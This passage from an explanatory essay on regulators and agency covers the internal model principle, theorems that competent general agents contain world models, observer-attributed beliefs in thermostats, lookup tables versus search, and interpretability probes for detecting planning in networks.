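Wentworth then gives conditions under which a regulator does have to store a model. Information must arrive in two stages, so that the regulator has to remember something from the first. Suppose a mouse gets a clue about whether cheese is on the left or the right, and has to act later. If it only ever has to choose a side, it can remember "left" and forget whether the chance was 70 or 90 percent. But if it may also be offered a certain reward worth 80 percent as much as the cheese, it should go left if the chance was 90 percent and take the reward if it was 70, so it has to remember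 which it was. If the later choices are varied enough, it has to remember the exact probabilities. If its memory is also as small as possible, it stores nothing else, so the memory corresponds exactly to the probabilities of the possible states, which is a model in the ordinary sense.

Real systems seldom make optimal decisions or store as little as possible, so the result applies to them only loosely. Still, it shows why a system needs a model. The mouse needs one because its later choices vary. If it always faced the same choice, it could succeed without one.

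### The internal model principle

Engineers reached a firmer conclusion by setting a stricter standard of success. Suppose that a system's deviation x from its target changes according to

dx/dt = −x + u + d

where u is the controller's correction and d is a constant disturbance of 1. Without any correction, x settles at 1. If the correction is proportional to the error, u = −9x, the equation becomes dx/dt = −10x + 1 and x settles at 0.1. The error can't disappear, because the correction would disappear with it. Using u = −99x reduces the error to 0.01, but no finite gain brings it to zero.

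Now add an accumulator z, which adds up the error over time:

u = −9x − z

dz/dt = 25x

The system can come to rest only when dz/dt is zero, so x must be zero and z must equal 1 to cancel the disturbance. If x and z both start at 0, x rises to about 0.07 and falls back, and z reaches 0.96 after one unit of time. If d changes to 3, z moves to 3. The accumulator ends up holding the size of the disturbance, although the controller measures only x.

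When the error is zero, the accumulator also follows the same rule as the disturbance. *Output regulation and internal model principle*, a textbook chapter, represents an unknown constant disturbance by the equation dw/dt = 0, and the accumulator then obeys dz/dt = 0. This controller fails if the disturbance follows a different rule. For example, if d grows by 1 per unit of time, z has to grow at the same rate, which requires a permanent error of 0.04. A second accumulator removes this error. For a disturbance that oscillates, the controller needs an oscillator of the same frequency, but its designer does not need to know the amplitude or phase in advance.

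Francis and Wonham (1975) proved a general version for linear systems in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*. A regulator that keeps the error at zero even when the system's parameters change slightly must have feedback and, inside the feedback loop, a model of how the outside signals behave. Wonham and Francis (1976) developed the idea further in *The internal model principle of control theory*, and Wonham (2018) gave a version under the same title that uses only sets and functions. The 2018 version assumes that the system always settles into perfect tracking, that only an error can drive the controller from outside, and that the controller can in effect observe the outside signal.

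A controller driven only by error receives no information about the outside signal while the error is zero. If the signal keeps changing during that time and the controller's corrections keep matching it, the controller must be generating those changes by its own rule. That rule must therefore copy the one that governs the signal.

The conclusion that a controller must contain an accumulator depends largely on requiring regulation to be both exact and robust. A controller with u fixed at −1 also brings the error to zero when d is exactly 1, but if d becomes 1.2, x settles at 0.2. If regulation need not be exact, the conclusion no longer follows, since u = −99x comes within 0.01 of the target without an accumulator. The thermostat from the earlier section keeps a house within half a degree of 20 in very different weather, yet no part of it stores information about the weather. An observer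 who can measure only to the nearest tenth of a degree may be unable to tell exact return from approximate return.

Cutting off the information shows the difference better. If the sensor fails and always reads zero, the accumulator stays at 1 and the system stays on target. Under u = −9x, the correction vanishes and x drifts to 1. This experiment reveals that the accumulator had stored information, but only about the disturbance. It can't foresee a change in d, and after the sensor fails it can't respond to one either.

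### Agents that can reach many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a result about agents instead of controllers. They assume an environment with finitely many states, in which every state can be reached from every other and the probabilities of moving between states stay fixed. The agent observes the state fully, has at least two available actions, and always acts the same way given the same history and goal. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. The goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

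The agent is competent up to depth n if its chance of achieving each goal of at most that depth is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem says that the agent's policy alone then determines an estimate of every transition probability P, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to another given state. The error of this estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

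If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for a depth of 101 and 0.007 for a depth of 10,001. The bound is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001 and the depth is 101, the error could be almost five times as large as P, so an agent can be competent without knowing much about unlikely transitions.

Richens and colleagues prove this by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose an action opens a stuck door 30 percent of the time. The agent has to try it ten times, and can aim for the door to open either at most r times or more than r times. When r is 2, "more than 2" is the better choice, with a 62 percent chance of success. When r is 3, "at most 3" is better, with a 65 percent chance. Someone who sees an optimal agent switch between these two cases can infer that the door opens between about 26 and 35 percent of the time, without ever seeing the door. More attempts narrow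 the range.

The team also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Even so, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

Short-sighted agents are an exception. If every goal must be achieved on the next step, an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to partial observability and stochasticity, and shows that less general agents also carry enough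 information to reconstruct a model.

Recovery alone does not show that a system can pursue many goals, since a marble or a thermostat can return to one target without being able to pursue any other. Competence at many goals is closer to what Flint called retargetability.

Recovery from parameter changes may reveal more than recovery from pushes. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier result by Richens and Tom Everitt (2024) that an agent able to adapt to enough different changes in its environment must have learned a model of causes. They argue that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment. In a fixed environment, an agent can plan well if it knows only that low barometer readings and stormy weather occur together. But if someone moves the needle by hand, the agent also has to know that the needle doesn't cause the storm. The homeostat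 coped with reversed connections by trying random settings, so recovery from a few kinds of change doesn't establish such knowledge.

### Beliefs attributed by an observer

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) defend the old slogan that every good regulator has a model. They do this by changing what it means to have a model. They consider an agent and an environment that change deterministically, in steps. The agent's state determines its action, the environment responds with a new state and a sensor reading, and the reading changes the agent's state. An observer chooses which combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good combinations, called a regulating set, that the system never leaves once inside.

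The observer can then infer a system's beliefs from its regulating set. Suppose a room warms by 1 degree per step when its heater is on and cools by 1 degree per step when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21. The system cycles through four combinations, which make up the regulating set: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. When the heater is on, the temperature can only be 19 or 20, so the thermostat "believes" that it is 19 or 20. When the heater is off, the thermostat "believes" that it is 20 or 21.

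The thermostat's beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would, except that the thermostat discards some information. Someone who knows that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees with the heater on expects it to be at 20 or 21 next. A reading of 21 rules out 20 and switches the heater off, but the thermostat's new belief is "20 or 21", which is true but less exact than the reading. Virgo and colleagues prove that every good regulator can be interpreted in this way, with beliefs that always imply that its goal is currently satisfied.

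The theorem covers every good regulator because it allows the beliefs to be trivial. A doorstop holds a door open and has only one state, so its single belief never changes. Likewise, a bowl regulates the position of a marble and is credited with a permanent belief that the marble is inside it. By contrast, Virgo and colleagues describe a detective whose beliefs would change with every clue. They stress that the observer chooses the agent's boundary, the goal and the regulating set, so the model depends as much on the observer's choices as on the system.

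Their definition also covers staying in a good set, not returning to it. If an open window cools the room to 15 degrees, the system is outside the regulating set, even though the heater will warm the room to 19 in four steps. To include that recovery, the observer has to count the colder states along the way as good, which makes the goal less specific.

### A table of responses

An agent in the five-cell corridor from the previous section could store a table that assigns the action "step right" to cells 1 to 4. It would reach cell 5 from every cell and return there after every push without comparing options, so its recovery would not be evidence of search.

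A table that listed a good action for every history and every goal up to some depth would also meet the world-model theorem's competence condition, and an observer could extract the transition probabilities from its entries. "Contain" in the paper's title therefore means that the policy determines the model, whatever form the policy takes. Richens and colleagues state that they prove that a model exists, not that the agent plans with it. Even a system with an explicit model need not search, since a program can predict tomorrow's weather without choosing anything. A mesa-controller could likewise have an accurate model and still choose its actions by habit.

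*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* rules out a lookup table by comparing a program's length with the space the table would need. Tests alone can't do this, because a table can store the answers to any finite set of tests. But if a table's M entries, counting inputs and outputs, are all different, it needs at least M × log₂ M bits, even when compressed efficiently. Under that condition, about 31,400 correct answers are enough to show that a million-bit program isn't just a table.

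Size can rule out a stored table only when the task is large compared with the program. For one of Dash's 8-by-8 grids, a table of moves for every cell and goal would need about 64,000 bits by the same method, far less than the network's 17,000 weights take up at 32 bits each. Ruling out a table also doesn't show that a program searches, since it might follow a short rule such as "always step right". A commenter on the article objected that most real programs mix calculation with stored answers. The author agreed that there is a spectrum but thought the distinction still helps predict what a program will do with untried inputs.

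*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* attributes to Scott Garrabrant the general question of whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. The project it describes ended before its members could find and prove a theorem. Part of the difficulty is that a lookup table could produce the behavior, but something has to fill in the table, possibly a designer or a training process that used search. The behavior would then be evidence of a search in the system's history, but not of one going on inside it now.

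### Restoring a state and anticipating one

Conant and Ashby noticed that some regulators act before there is an error to correct. A center in a cow's brain increases heat production when the blood cools. But if someone puts a temperature recorder in the brain and blows ice-cold air past the cow, the recorded temperature rises without falling first. The skin detects the cold, and the body responds before the blood has cooled. Conant and Ashby considered correction by error an inferior method because it can't begin until some error has occurred.

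*A Matter of Time* treats this difference as a threshold between having goals and being an agent. On its account, a system can be goal-directed by restoring the conditions that keep it going. To be an agent, it must also act in light of possible futures, using internal variables that it produces, maintains and revises itself. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because its designers fixed what it senses, what it controls and what counts as success.

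Acting early is not enough to establish this, because the cow's response could be a fixed reflex that links cold skin to more heat. *A Matter of Time* proposes a test with two parts. Researchers would first look for internal variables that help predict whether the system will remain viable, beyond what its present surroundings and reactions already predict. They would then disrupt those variables and see whether adaptive action suffers more than general damage or a loss of energy would explain. Both parts are needed, because a variable that only predicts viability may be a by-product with no effect on the system's actions, and one that only causes harm when disrupted may belong to ordinary feedback.

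The article suggests trying this on the slime mold *Physarum*, a single cell without a nervous system. The result would be strong if disturbing the cell's internal calcium rhythms impaired its adaptive movement even when the usual signals from its surroundings remained available. The proposal is preliminary, and simple devices might pass part of the test. For example, the accumulator's z helps to predict how far x will stray, and resetting z to zero sends the system off target. The further requirement that the system produce and revise such variables itself therefore matters a lot, but it is harder to test.

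### Evidence from inside a network

Engineers can record and alter everything that happens inside a trained network, which is rarely possible with an animal. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, researchers often train a probe, a small program that predicts some feature of the world from activations, the numbers the network computes while running. For a network that plays a board game, the feature might be the position of the pieces. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information. To test whether the network uses it, the researchers change the activations as if a piece had moved and check whether the network's choice of move changes to match.

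Richens and colleagues compare probing with their own method, which needs only the policy and so works even when a company keeps a network's weights private. Their method can miss knowledge in an agent that has a good model but plans badly, and a probe might find that knowledge. But researchers fit each probe to a particular network and task, and it can be unclear whether the model is in the network, the probe or both.

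Showing that a system searches takes more evidence than showing that it has a model. Researchers would need to find activations that represent several possible actions or their results, along with some evaluation of each, and show that changing one evaluation changes which action the system chooses. Dash's agents meet a minimal version of this standard by design, because they compare neighboring cells. In networks that nobody designed to plan, researchers have to look for this structure. Richens and colleagues cite recent studies suggesting that some of these networks learn to plan.

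Internal evidence could also help when disturbing a system can't reveal its goal, as with an agent that never reaches the requested cell. If the agent's activations represent that cell as its destination, and changing the representation changes its route, there is some reason to say that it was trying to get there and failing.
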